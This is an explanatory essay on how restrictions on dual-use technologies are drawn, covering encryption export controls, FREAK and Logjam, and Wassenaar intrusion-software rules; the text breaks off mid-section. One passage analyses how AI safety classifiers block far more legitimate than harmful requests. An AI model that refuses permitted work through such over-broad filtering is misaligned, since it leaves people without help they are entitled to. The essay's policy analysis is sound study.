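# How narrowly restrictions on general-purpose technologies have been drawn: encryption, stem cells, gain-of-function research, chemical precursors and AI

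## What makes a restriction narrow, and how its side effects are measured

Governments often want to stop one dangerous use of a technology that also has many good ones. Encryption protects bank transfers and hides criminals' messages. Some chemicals used to make weapons are also used to make dyes and plastics, and an AI model may give much the same answer to a security engineer and to someone planning a break-in. Officials regulating any of these technologies face the question of whether a rule can stop the dangerous use without holding back the rest.

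### Basic terms

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many fields use and many other inventions depend on, such as the electric motor. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) noted in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that such technologies keep improving, and that each improvement makes research in other industries more productive. By the same reasoning, a rule that slows the technology also slows invention in industries its drafters never thought about.

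Most of these technologies are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both beneficial and harmful uses. Some fertilisers, for example, can be used to make bombs. If a government restricts their sale, the *target* (the specific use the restriction is meant to stop) is bomb-making. The *wider technology* is the legitimate activity that shares materials or methods with the target, here farming and gardening. *Spillover* is any loss to that legitimate activity, such as a poorer crop because a farmer had to wait for a permit.

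Regulators can seldom observe danger directly, so they write rules around a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) gave the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which uses age as a proxy because officials can check it more easily than irresponsible driving. The rule shows *over-inclusion*, meaning that it restricts more than its purpose requires, because it keeps a careful fifteen-year-old off the road. It also shows *under-inclusion* because it lets a reckless forty-year-old drive, which is the kind of activity it was meant to prevent.

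Schauer argues that any rule will sometimes fail to fit its purpose. If officials set a rule aside whenever it gives the wrong result for its purpose, they are treating it as a rule of thumb. He adds that large categories are more likely than small ones both to include things they shouldn't and to miss things they should. That is a reason to draft narrowly, but the useful measure of narrowness is how closely a restriction stays to its target, not how few things it covers. A ban on a single chemical, for example, is narrow if only weapon-makers want the chemical, but very broad if half the dye industry needs it.

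An *exemption* releases some users, products or purposes from a restriction, as when a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign lets in a guide dog. Schauer observes that an official who grants an exemption seems to claim less power than one who extends the ban to bears, though he warns that this impression depends on which official mistakes one fears more.

### Where a rule can draw its line

A restriction is easiest to check when it is defined by a technical threshold. US export controls on encryption, for instance, long depended on key length, so anyone with a product's specification could tell whether it exceeded the limit. But if the threshold isn't updated as technology advances, a limit that once singled out military equipment can end up covering ordinary consumer goods.

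A restriction can list the items it forbids or controls. US law requires health and agriculture officials to keep a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, the "select agents", and to review and republish it. A list gives clear notice, but it can include only what its writers know about and have thought to describe. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies one such gap in the select agent programme, which covers only whole genomes even though laboratories can order synthetic pieces of them.

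A rule can also depend on a person's purpose, such as a law that punishes carrying lockpicks only when the carrier means to burgle. In principle this kind of rule fits best, because it is defined by the danger itself, but purposes are hard to see. Schauer contrasts a police officer who tickets everyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can follow the purpose of the law more closely, but drivers have to guess what she will consider safe.

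Other rules restrict who may do something, such as the driving age and *trusted access*, a scheme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. The burden shifts to whoever does the vetting, and the legitimate users who lose out tend to be those without an institution behind them, such as students and very small firms.

Finally, a government can attach a condition to public money, as the United States did with research on human embryonic stem cells. Such a condition does not restrict privately funded work. It may fit well if the aim is only to keep taxpayers from supporting the research, but it is badly under-inclusive if the research is dangerous wherever it happens.

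### How a narrow text comes to have wide effects

Spillover travels by four routes, and only direct coverage, where the rule's words simply take in legitimate activity, is visible in the text.

The burden of compliance is harder to see. Two US laws of 2001 and 2002 left research on anthrax and Ebola legal but added procedures and restricted who could handle the microbes. Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted the papers that followed. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported that output per million dollars of funding fell from 17 papers to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. The total number of papers rose because the government was spending much more on research into these microbes. That spending could also have lowered output per dollar, if the money arrived faster than laboratories could absorb it. The researchers used another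 bacterium, *Klebsiella*, as a control, which helps account for changes across microbiology but does much less to account for a surge of money aimed at possible bioweapons. The laws probably explain some of the drop, but the evidence doesn't justify attributing all of it to them.

A third route is avoidance caused by uncertainty, where people stay away from permitted work because they cannot tell how officials will treat it. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied a nearly pure case. In 2003 members of Congress attacked several research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, mostly for studies of sexual behaviour, and a staff member then mistakenly sent the agency a much longer list of grants. The agency reviewed and defended every one, and no scientist lost funding. Yet of the 82 scientists who answered the survey, 51% said that they now removed "red flag" words from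 their applications, and about a quarter had reframed or dropped studies. Nobody had prohibited anything, so direct coverage cannot explain these changes. An actual prohibition with unclear limits gives people a stronger reason to keep away, since dropping a borderline project usually harms a firm or a university far less than a prosecution would.

The last route is damage to products or infrastructure that other people rely on. If making two versions of a product is too expensive, a manufacturer may sell the restricted version everywhere, including to customers the rule does not mention. When the product is a general-purpose technology, those customers build other products on it.

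A restriction can also do less harm than its wording suggests. A broadly worded licensing rule does little harm if officials grant licences in a day. Stopping misuse can even help the wider technology. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley reported an estimate that people would see 300 times as many spam emails if firms had not invested in filtering, and email would be worth much less to everyone.

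### Measuring the loss

Measuring spillover means comparing what happened with a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Nobody can observe that directly. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating policy, describes the usual substitute, which is a group or period that the policy did not affect.

The standard way to use such a group is *difference-in-differences*. In an invented example, a country starts to require licences for work on one family of bacteria. Laboratories in that field published 200 papers in the year before the rule and 180 in the year after, while a similar field that needed no licences went from 200 to 230. A before-and-after comparison suggests a loss of 20 papers. Difference-in-differences assumes that the restricted field would also have gained 30 without the rule, so the estimated loss is 50.

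The whole result depends on that assumption. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common design errors, points out that two groups that moved in parallel before a policy might have diverged afterward even without it, and no data can rule this out. When each group is observed only once before the policy and once after, as in the example, an analyst cannot even check whether they moved in parallel beforehand.

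A further difficulty arises if the rule also affects the comparison group. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that the method then yields only the gap between the effects on the two groups. The invented figures fit at least three stories:

| What the scientists did | Papers each field would have published without the rule | Effect on restricted field | Effect on comparison field | Estimate |
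|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison field carried on as before | 230 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Scientists grew wary of both fields | 260 | −80 | −30 | −50 |
| Some moved to the comparison field | 210 | −30 | +20 | −50 |

The country has lost 110 papers in the second story and 10 in the third, but the estimate is the same. Had the rule hurt both fields equally, the estimate would have been zero. This is a problem for studying general-purpose technologies, which by definition affect many other fields. The *Magenta Book* adds that comparison is less feasible when a policy starts everywhere at once or when its effects build up slowly, and both are common with national bans.

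Surveys can detect avoidance that doesn't show up in output figures, but their results depend on who answers and how candidly. Kempner wrote to 162 scientists and heard from about half. The share of all 162 who had changed their wording could be anywhere from about 26%, if none of the 80 who didn't reply had done so, to about 75%, if all of them had. Surveys of people in a field also miss anyone who never entered it.

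When a rule works by screening, the natural measure of its side effects is the rate of *false positives*, the legitimate requests, projects or items that it blocks by mistake or out of caution. AI companies screen with *safety classifiers*, smaller automated systems that check requests to a model, or its answers, and block those they judge risky. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are legitimate. For the two groups to be equal in size, the filter's error rate on legitimate requests would have to fall to about 0.01%.

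The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a well-known calculation of this kind for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. A lie detector set to catch 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 but misses 8 of the spies. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. Only a more accurate test, or a cheap and reliable second check on the people flagged, reduces both.

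A false-positive rate counts every mistaken refusal equally, whether the user spends ten seconds rephrasing or abandons a project. It also leaves out people who stopped asking after an earlier refusal. Calculating the rate requires someone to decide which requests were legitimate.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

The problem is older than modern AI. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) credits the phrase "dual-use dilemma" to Miller and Selgelid, who wrote about biology in 2007. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) called the AI version the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", meaning that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of an AI system also hinders good ones. They proposed that decision-makers estimate two quantities and multiply them.

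- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

(Their prose inverts the second ratio at one point, but the formula and the rest of the argument treat a high value as good.) In the filter example, misuses are about one ten-thousandth as common as uses, and the filter is 99 times as likely to block a misuse as a use. If a block removes all of a request's harm or value, the product exceeds 1 only when the average misuse does more than about 101 times as much harm as the average use does good. A filter with these error rates might well be worth using against requests for help with a biological weapon, even after allowing for the many people who ask and would never succeed, but it would not be worth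 using against requests for an insulting poem.

Anderljung and Hazell concede that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt, because they act long before any harm, when little is known about the user's intention. A thief might ask how best to hack a given network, but so might the network's own security staff. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that refusing whole topics is too crude for such requests. Society mostly deals with deliberate harm later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, which Anderljung and Hazell think is usually better targeted.

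They see a case for restricting the capability itself when those later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Their abstract joins the three conditions with "and", but the body of the paper treats each as a consideration that strengthens the case. Nuclear weapons illustrate the first condition, since defending against them is so difficult that states try to stop their spread. For the second, they distinguish tools that do more harm than good, such as an app that undresses people in photographs, from tools that are valuable on balance but could contribute to a catastrophe. For the latter, the size of the danger justifies spending heavily on a precise restriction. The most targeted measures they discuss, such as watermarking generated images or investigating users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, barely affect legitimate use.

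The case for restriction varies across Anderljung and Hazell's examples. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery program, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a higher predicted lethality than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell favour putting such programs behind an interface that withholds highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who work on antidotes. But screening by companies that synthesise chemicals probably matters more, because the researchers built their program from public data and software, and a determined group could do the same. Fraudulent emails tailored to one victim are a poorer candidate for restriction, because a model can hardly distinguish them from marketing, and better screening of incoming mail would catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. For filters on image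 generators and language models, Anderljung and Hazell asked other researchers to estimate the tradeoff empirically.

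## US export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments held almost all of the most advanced methods. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held most of them. Banks, software companies and academic mathematicians then began developing encryption too, and the government had to decide how much of their work could leave the country.

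### Encryption as a munition

The fullest public account of the controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee that wrote it, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that the controls served two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad so that the NSA could keep reading foreign traffic. The other was to keep the government informed, because companies had to show officials how a product worked before they could export it.

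The government wanted to keep strong encryption from people whose messages the NSA wanted to read. It could hardly publish a list of those people, so it restricted the export of products instead. The State Department's Munitions List covered nearly any device or program "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". To export one, a company needed approval from the department, which took advice from the NSA. The department could refuse on broad grounds and take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decision.

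The Commerce Department kept a second list, for dual-use goods, with much easier terms. Its officials had 120 days to decide, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent. A product on the Commerce list usually went through review only once. Much of the history of the controls consists of decisions to move particular kinds of encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's.

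### The 40-bit limit

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Someone without the key can try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years |
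| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

A search through all possible keys finds the right one, on average, after trying half of them. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. But if computer speed doubles every 18 months, as the committee assumed, then after 24 years a 56-bit key can be found as quickly as a 40-bit key could at the start.

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Mass-market software could go to the Commerce list if it used either of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. The terms also capped the public keys that programs use to agree on a secret key at 512 bits. (That number isn't comparable with the other, because mathematicians have much faster ways to attack a public key than trying every possibility.)

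The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Encryption at that length did not stay secure for long. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days. The following January, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also broke one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer.

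Key length is an easy proxy to check, but a short key weakens protection against everybody, and a key the NSA can break will sooner or later be breakable by a student. The committee proposed raising the limit to 56 bits, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977, and raising it again from time to time. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded organisations could break it. This proved too optimistic in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that had cost it under $250,000.

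### Exemptions for functions, users and products

Encryption methods can also authenticate messages by proving who sent them or showing that nobody has altered them. Authentication does not hide a message from eavesdroppers, so restricting it does not help intelligence collection. The government began moving authentication products to the Commerce list case by case in 1987 and moved the whole category in 1990. Formally, this made the controls much less over-inclusive.

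In practice the controls also discouraged exempt uses, because the same algorithm can often provide both authentication and secrecy. Kerberos, a free program for checking the identity of users on a network, also contained a small amount of code for secrecy. Most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that authentication relied on, to avoid trouble with the export rules. According to the National Research Council, nobody was known to have asked for a formal ruling on a version that kept only authentication. One company told the council's committee that it had removed every encryption feature from a product, including authentication, because of the export hurdles it expected. A better-worded exemption might not have helped, since many companies either didn't know about the existing one or didn't trust it.

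Companies could export products with keys of any length if the products were meant only for banking or money transactions, because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. Banks were also the main customers for encryption when the government made this exception. Online commerce then made the category less clear, because shops, suppliers and their customers began sending payment details too. One company won permission to export strong encryption for online purchases, but only for a small portion of each message.

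The policy for other favoured users was informal. The State Department generally gave licences to foreign offices of US-controlled companies, but this practice wasn't set out in any regulation, and a seller often couldn't find out in advance whether a customer qualified. Officials told one company that approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices would be a "rubber-stamp", but it was still waiting more than a year later. In another case, intruders copied files at a multinational's customer support site in China. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the site didn't easily fit the policy because a Chinese company owned it.

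The State Department and the NSA also claimed authority over programs that contained no encryption but had "sockets" into which a user could plug encryption bought elsewhere. The regulations didn't mention such programs. One major vendor told the committee that it hesitated to build software in separate modules, a standard engineering practice, for fear that an internal connection between modules would bring the software under the controls.

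Americans travelling abroad with encryption on a laptop for their own use needed a temporary export licence and risked criminal penalties without one. Officials agreed that carrying it was harmless. The government promised an exemption in February 1994 but did not issue it until February 1996.

### Key recovery and the retreat from it

During the 1990s the government also tried to use the export rules to promote *key recovery*, or key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority. In 1993, after AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market, the White House proposed a standard built around the Clipper chip, which had a key the government could access. Almost all the written comments opposed the proposal, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994.

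The Clinton administration used export licences to make key recovery more attractive. Under a policy announced in October 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list, but without some of that list's usual advantages. For example, officials did not have to consider equivalent foreign products, and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy. A company could export products with keys of any length if they included key recovery. It could also export 56-bit products without recovery for two years if it committed to developing a recoverable version.

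The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, the Commerce Department's own defence of the policy, listed results up to September 1997. Forty companies had filed plans for key recovery products, and the bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight had submitted products for review, of which four had passed. Companies had to file a plan to export 56-bit encryption, so the forty plans are weak evidence that anyone wanted key recovery, and companies had told the department that there was no market for it.

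The government gave way in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out.

| Year | What companies could export more easily | What the line depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Authentication products | Function |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Key length and type of sale |
| 1996 | 56-bit products, or any length with key recovery | Key length and a promise about design |
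| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise; any length for US subsidiaries, insurers, health users and some online merchants | Key length and user |
| 2000 | Any length for most non-government users; retail products for any buyer | User, type of sale and destination |

The rules of January 2000 still required a technical review before export and reports on many sales. They excluded seven countries that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism. That October, the government dropped the distinction between government and private buyers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

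This line was much closer to the original target than key length had been. A foreign ministry buying specialised equipment still faced scrutiny, while a foreign dentist did not. The line also missed more of the people the controls were meant to stop, because a drug smuggler could now buy a strong retail product like anybody else. The government had cited smugglers and terrorists in defending the controls, so it had given up part of its stated purpose.

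Encryption designed for military use is still on the Munitions List, and commercial encryption is still on the Commerce list. Companies can export most ordinary commercial products without an individual licence, whatever the key length, though some must first file for a classification or report to the government. They still need licences for embargoed destinations and for selling certain specialised items, such as code-breaking tools and high-capacity network equipment, to many foreign governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, also still covers encryption and later added hacking tools to its lists.

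### Published source code and *Bernstein v. United States*

The Munitions List covered information as well as products. In the late 1970s an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. From 1980 cryptographers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication. The agency requested few changes, and the National Research Council reported no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

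Software was harder to control because source code, the text that programmers write, both describes a method and provides most of what a computer needs to carry it out. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* came with a disk containing code also printed in the book. When the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department allowed him to export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. The National Research Council thought the decision had some logic, since typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and a policy of denying access depends on many small obstacles. But it conceded that controls taken to this extreme looked "manifestly ridiculous".

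The internet made the meaning of "export" uncertain. If a foreigner downloaded a program from a US website, it was unclear whether the exporter was the foreigner or the person who had posted it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept such a posting if the name of the file or its directory changed every few minutes and a notice restricted it to users in the United States and Canada.

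Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written, post a program that used it and discuss both at public meetings. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a demand for official permission before speaking, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in May 1999.

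*Bernstein* did not itself end the controls, though it is often remembered as the case that did. The appeals court withdrew its opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules on source code in January 2000, before that panel ruled. Other judges had disagreed with Patel. A court in Washington dismissed Karn's suit in 1996, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the code as expression or as a working device. The litigation probably pushed the government to relax the rules, but companies and privacy groups were also pressing for the change, and several congressional committees had approved bills that would have required it.

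### Weaker products at home

No US law limited the encryption that Americans could sell or use inside the country, and specialised security products were available at full strength. But most people get encryption as a feature of a browser, an operating system or an office program, and the export rules weakened the protection those products gave Americans.

Netscape offered two versions of its widely used web browser. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. The downloadable version was limited to the strength allowed for export because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much easier that the weaker version became far more common even among Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

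Writing a second version of a product with a longer encryption key cost relatively little. The main expense was marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions for years, and it multiplied if the product ran on many kinds of computer. US information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a domestic-only version had to recover its costs from about half the market. Many companies therefore settled on a single product with encryption weak enough to export.

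Unpredictable export licensing discouraged companies from including strong encryption. The committee accepted that these were market decisions, and companies would arguably have supplied strong encryption if enough Americans had insisted on it. But although manufacturers routinely change plugs, voltages and languages for different countries, they can look up a country's voltage and couldn't predict whether they would get a licence. Officials might refuse one for classified reasons that they couldn't disclose, and the applicant had no independent body to appeal to. Small companies without specialist lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

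The committee concluded that the controls had reduced the strength of encryption in many integrated products sold in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, which worried about criminals using encryption at home, also told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" domestic sales. The FBI presumably welcomed this, but it was a side effect of controls whose stated purpose was foreign intelligence, and it affected people the rule did not mention.

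### Foreign products and lost sales

Critics argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. An ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems, a US computer security company, had found 1,181 American and foreign encryption products by March 1996. An earlier count by the company included 450 available from foreign countries. The Commerce Department and the NSA published a study in January 1996 that found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer.

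These findings are compatible, because the company counted every kind of encryption product and the government looked for encryption built into everyday software. The survey also provided little information about quality, because the company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The committee read some of the brochures and found products with serious weaknesses, including a British one that accepted a one-character password. It had no reason to think that specialised US products were better on average.

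The estimates of what the controls cost the industry vary enormously.

| Who produced or circulated the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a National Computer Security Association survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible exposure in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion a year |
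| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible exposure in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion a year |

All these figures reached the committee or Congress through industry groups. Such groups get most of their money from their members, who wanted looser controls. Only the smallest figure covers losses that companies said had already happened. The others cover sales that might be at risk, a much larger category.

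Even a neutral investigator would have struggled to measure the sales lost to export controls. If a foreign customer never invites an American company to bid, the reason may be the export rules or the price. If a customer rejects a $10 million computer system because its encryption is weak, the investigator could count the whole system as lost or only the encryption. The National Research Council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected this to grow. The sales lost could have been smaller, since this figure covers the whole market the controls affected.

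The approval rate for export licenses is a poor measure of spillover. Between December 1996 and September 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration approved 1,075 applications worth $3.3 billion and rejected 20 worth $1.1 million. But it also returned 97 applications, worth $238 million, without acting on them, and the rejection figures leave out anyone who never applied. Before this period, vendors had told the committee that they held products back after officials informally warned them to expect a refusal.

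### Export-grade keys in 2015

Web browsers and servers have to agree on an encryption method before they exchange anything private. Engineers in the 1990s wanted American servers to work with export versions of browsers, so they built weaker "export-grade" options into the shared protocols. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), a set of slides for a security conference, traces this history. It dates the protocol underlying modern web encryption to 1996 and notes that the protocol's 1999 successor still contained export cryptography. The controls on ordinary products largely ended in 2000, but many server operators left the weaker options on so that old software would still work.

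In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let someone who could interfere with a connection force it to use an export-grade key. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned all the secure web servers at public internet addresses every day for ones that still accepted such keys. Between 3 March and about a week later, the share that did fell from 36.7% to 6.5% among servers with certificates that browsers trust, from 26.3% to 11.8% among all servers, and from 9.6% to 8.5% among those at the million most popular domains.

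A group at Royal Holloway, University of London, scanned the whole IPv4 address space a week after the announcement. Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys* reports that the group found just under 10% of servers vulnerable, close to the Michigan figure. Threatpost (2016) reported that the original 37% had fallen well into single digits by the summer of 2016. Such a quick fall suggests that few operators really needed the old setting.

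The second flaw, Logjam, involved a different method of agreeing on keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) describes scans from March 2015 of all public IPv4 addresses and the million most popular domains. About 45,000 of the 539,000 secure sites at the popular domains (8.4%) accepted export-grade keys. Of 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates, 4.9% accepted export-grade keys and 3.4% were open to the attack. The FREAK and Logjam percentages can't be added because many servers may have had both flaws.

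The researchers counted exposed servers, not victims, so their studies do not show how much harm the flaws did. The export rules were also not the only cause. FREAK also depended on browser bugs and Logjam on a mistake in the protocol's design, and both depended on people failing for fifteen years to switch off old options when they could have. Without the export rules, however, there would have been little reason to create those options. The 512-bit keys at issue in Logjam match the cap in the 1992 terms. Adrian and colleagues note that the designers meant only the NSA to be able to break such keys, but that after two decades of faster computers and better algorithms, many others could too.

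### Was the delay worth it?

The government's best argument for the controls is that even a temporary delay was useful. Senior intelligence officials accepted that the spread of encryption would eventually reduce what they could read, but they wanted to postpone it. Each extra year in which foreign organisations sent their messages unprotected gave the NSA more readable traffic and more time to develop other methods. On this view, a few copies of a good program abroad did little harm, but tens of millions of people using encryption by default would do a great deal, so it made sense to concentrate on popular American software.

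There is good evidence that the controls caused some delay in the worldwide use of encryption. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, few foreign companies offered everyday software with encryption built in, and the controls clearly held back American exports of such software. From these facts, the National Research Council judged that the effect on worldwide use was "nontrivial". It recommended relaxing the controls but keeping some of them, partly to "buy time" for the security agencies.

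It is harder to establish how much delay the controls caused. Supporters pointed out that few people abroad used encryption, but few Americans used it either, even though they could buy any strength they liked. This suggests that lack of interest explains much of the low use, though the comparison is imperfect because the controls had weakened American products too.

The delay also worked best against the less important targets. Major powers made their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and the committee noted that hostile states were the most likely to pirate American software. The remaining targets were smaller governments, companies and individuals who relied on commercial products. Intercepting their messages may have been very valuable, but the public can't check because the evidence is classified.

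The government's claim that the controls worked is also hard to reconcile with the industry's largest loss estimates. Losses that large would have required many foreign customers to switch to strong foreign products, and the NSA would then have gained little from the controls. The committee thought that most customers were still buying American products with weak encryption in 1996. In that case the companies lost less and the NSA gained more, but other people could also read the customers' messages.

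By 1996 the case for a 40-bit limit was weak, since a student could break the keys and the committee expected the intelligence benefit to decline. There was a better case for some delay, and the committee's 56-bit proposal would have kept part of that benefit while giving ordinary users far more protection. But it would not have prevented the kind of problem found in 2015, because any weaker export version would have needed its own option in the shared protocols, and someone would have had to remember to remove it.

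## Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of some hacking tools. The arrangement dates from 1996. It had 41 member states in 2013 and now has 42, including the United States, Russia and almost every EU country. Members keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which they can change only by consensus. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides for itself which licences to grant.

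The controls targeted *spyware*, software that someone can secretly install on a phone or computer to monitor it remotely. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) recounts that after the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. France and Britain proposed the new controls, according to the trade site Learn Export Compliance. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy website, that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems, not restrict the *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that security researchers share.

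### What the 2013 wording covered

Under the agreed definition, "intrusion software" is software specifically built or adapted "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'" on a computer or phone. It must also extract or change data, or alter "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device runs instructions from outside. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine. The definition excludes debuggers, tools for taking software apart to see how it works, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

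The new entries covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, technical information) required to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. A company selling spyware to a police force would therefore need a licence for the control panel, but not for the code that ends up on the suspect's phone. The drafters apparently chose this indirect design so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the rules were poorly understood partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items. The technology entry also removed much of the protection for researchers, who could send an exploit abroad but might need a licence to explain how to write one.

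Security researchers objected that the wording described their own work. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher usually has to get past a device's defences and make it run a command, which nearly matches the text of the definition. Companies also hire *penetration testers* to find weaknesses in their networks before attackers do, and the testers use software that generates and delivers exploits. The computer scientist Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that the drafters had tried to define a technical capability without reference to anyone's intent, and that this doesn't work for software. Key length was a crude proxy in the encryption rules, but it separated strong products from weak ones. A penetration test and a spyware infection can use the same flaw and the same code, and differ mainly in whether the device's owner agreed to it.

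### Reporting a flaw to a foreign vendor

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a router and wants to tell the German company that makes it. She writes a description of the flaw and a short program that gets past the router's defences and runs a harmless command. She adds notes on how she made the program work reliably, and offers the company a tool she built to produce variants of the program for testing.

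| What she sends | Under the US proposal of 2015 | Under the US rule now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw | Unclear | No licence |
| Demonstration program | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Notes on writing the program | Licence | No licence |
| Tool that generates such programs | Licence | On the list, but a general exception normally covers it |

The first row was unclear because a bare description of a vulnerability falls short of instructions for an exploit, yet US officials said that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities". The word "proprietary" matters because the Wassenaar list exempts basic scientific research and technology available to the general public, as the 2013 blog post *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* pointed out. On the officials' reading, the researcher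 would have needed a licence to send her notes privately to the only company that could fix the router, but not to publish them where criminals could read them.

International teams faced the same difficulty every day. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the same American office. A security company with engineers in several countries might therefore have needed licences for its own staff to discuss an ongoing attack.

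### The 2015 proposal and the response

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's export office, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than exports for the US government. The new entries explicitly included penetration testing products. The bureau would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to business partners in some allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have applied a presumption of denial to any product that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities (exploits for flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about) or "rootkit" capabilities (which hide an intruder's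 presence). Applicants would have had to hand over source code on request.

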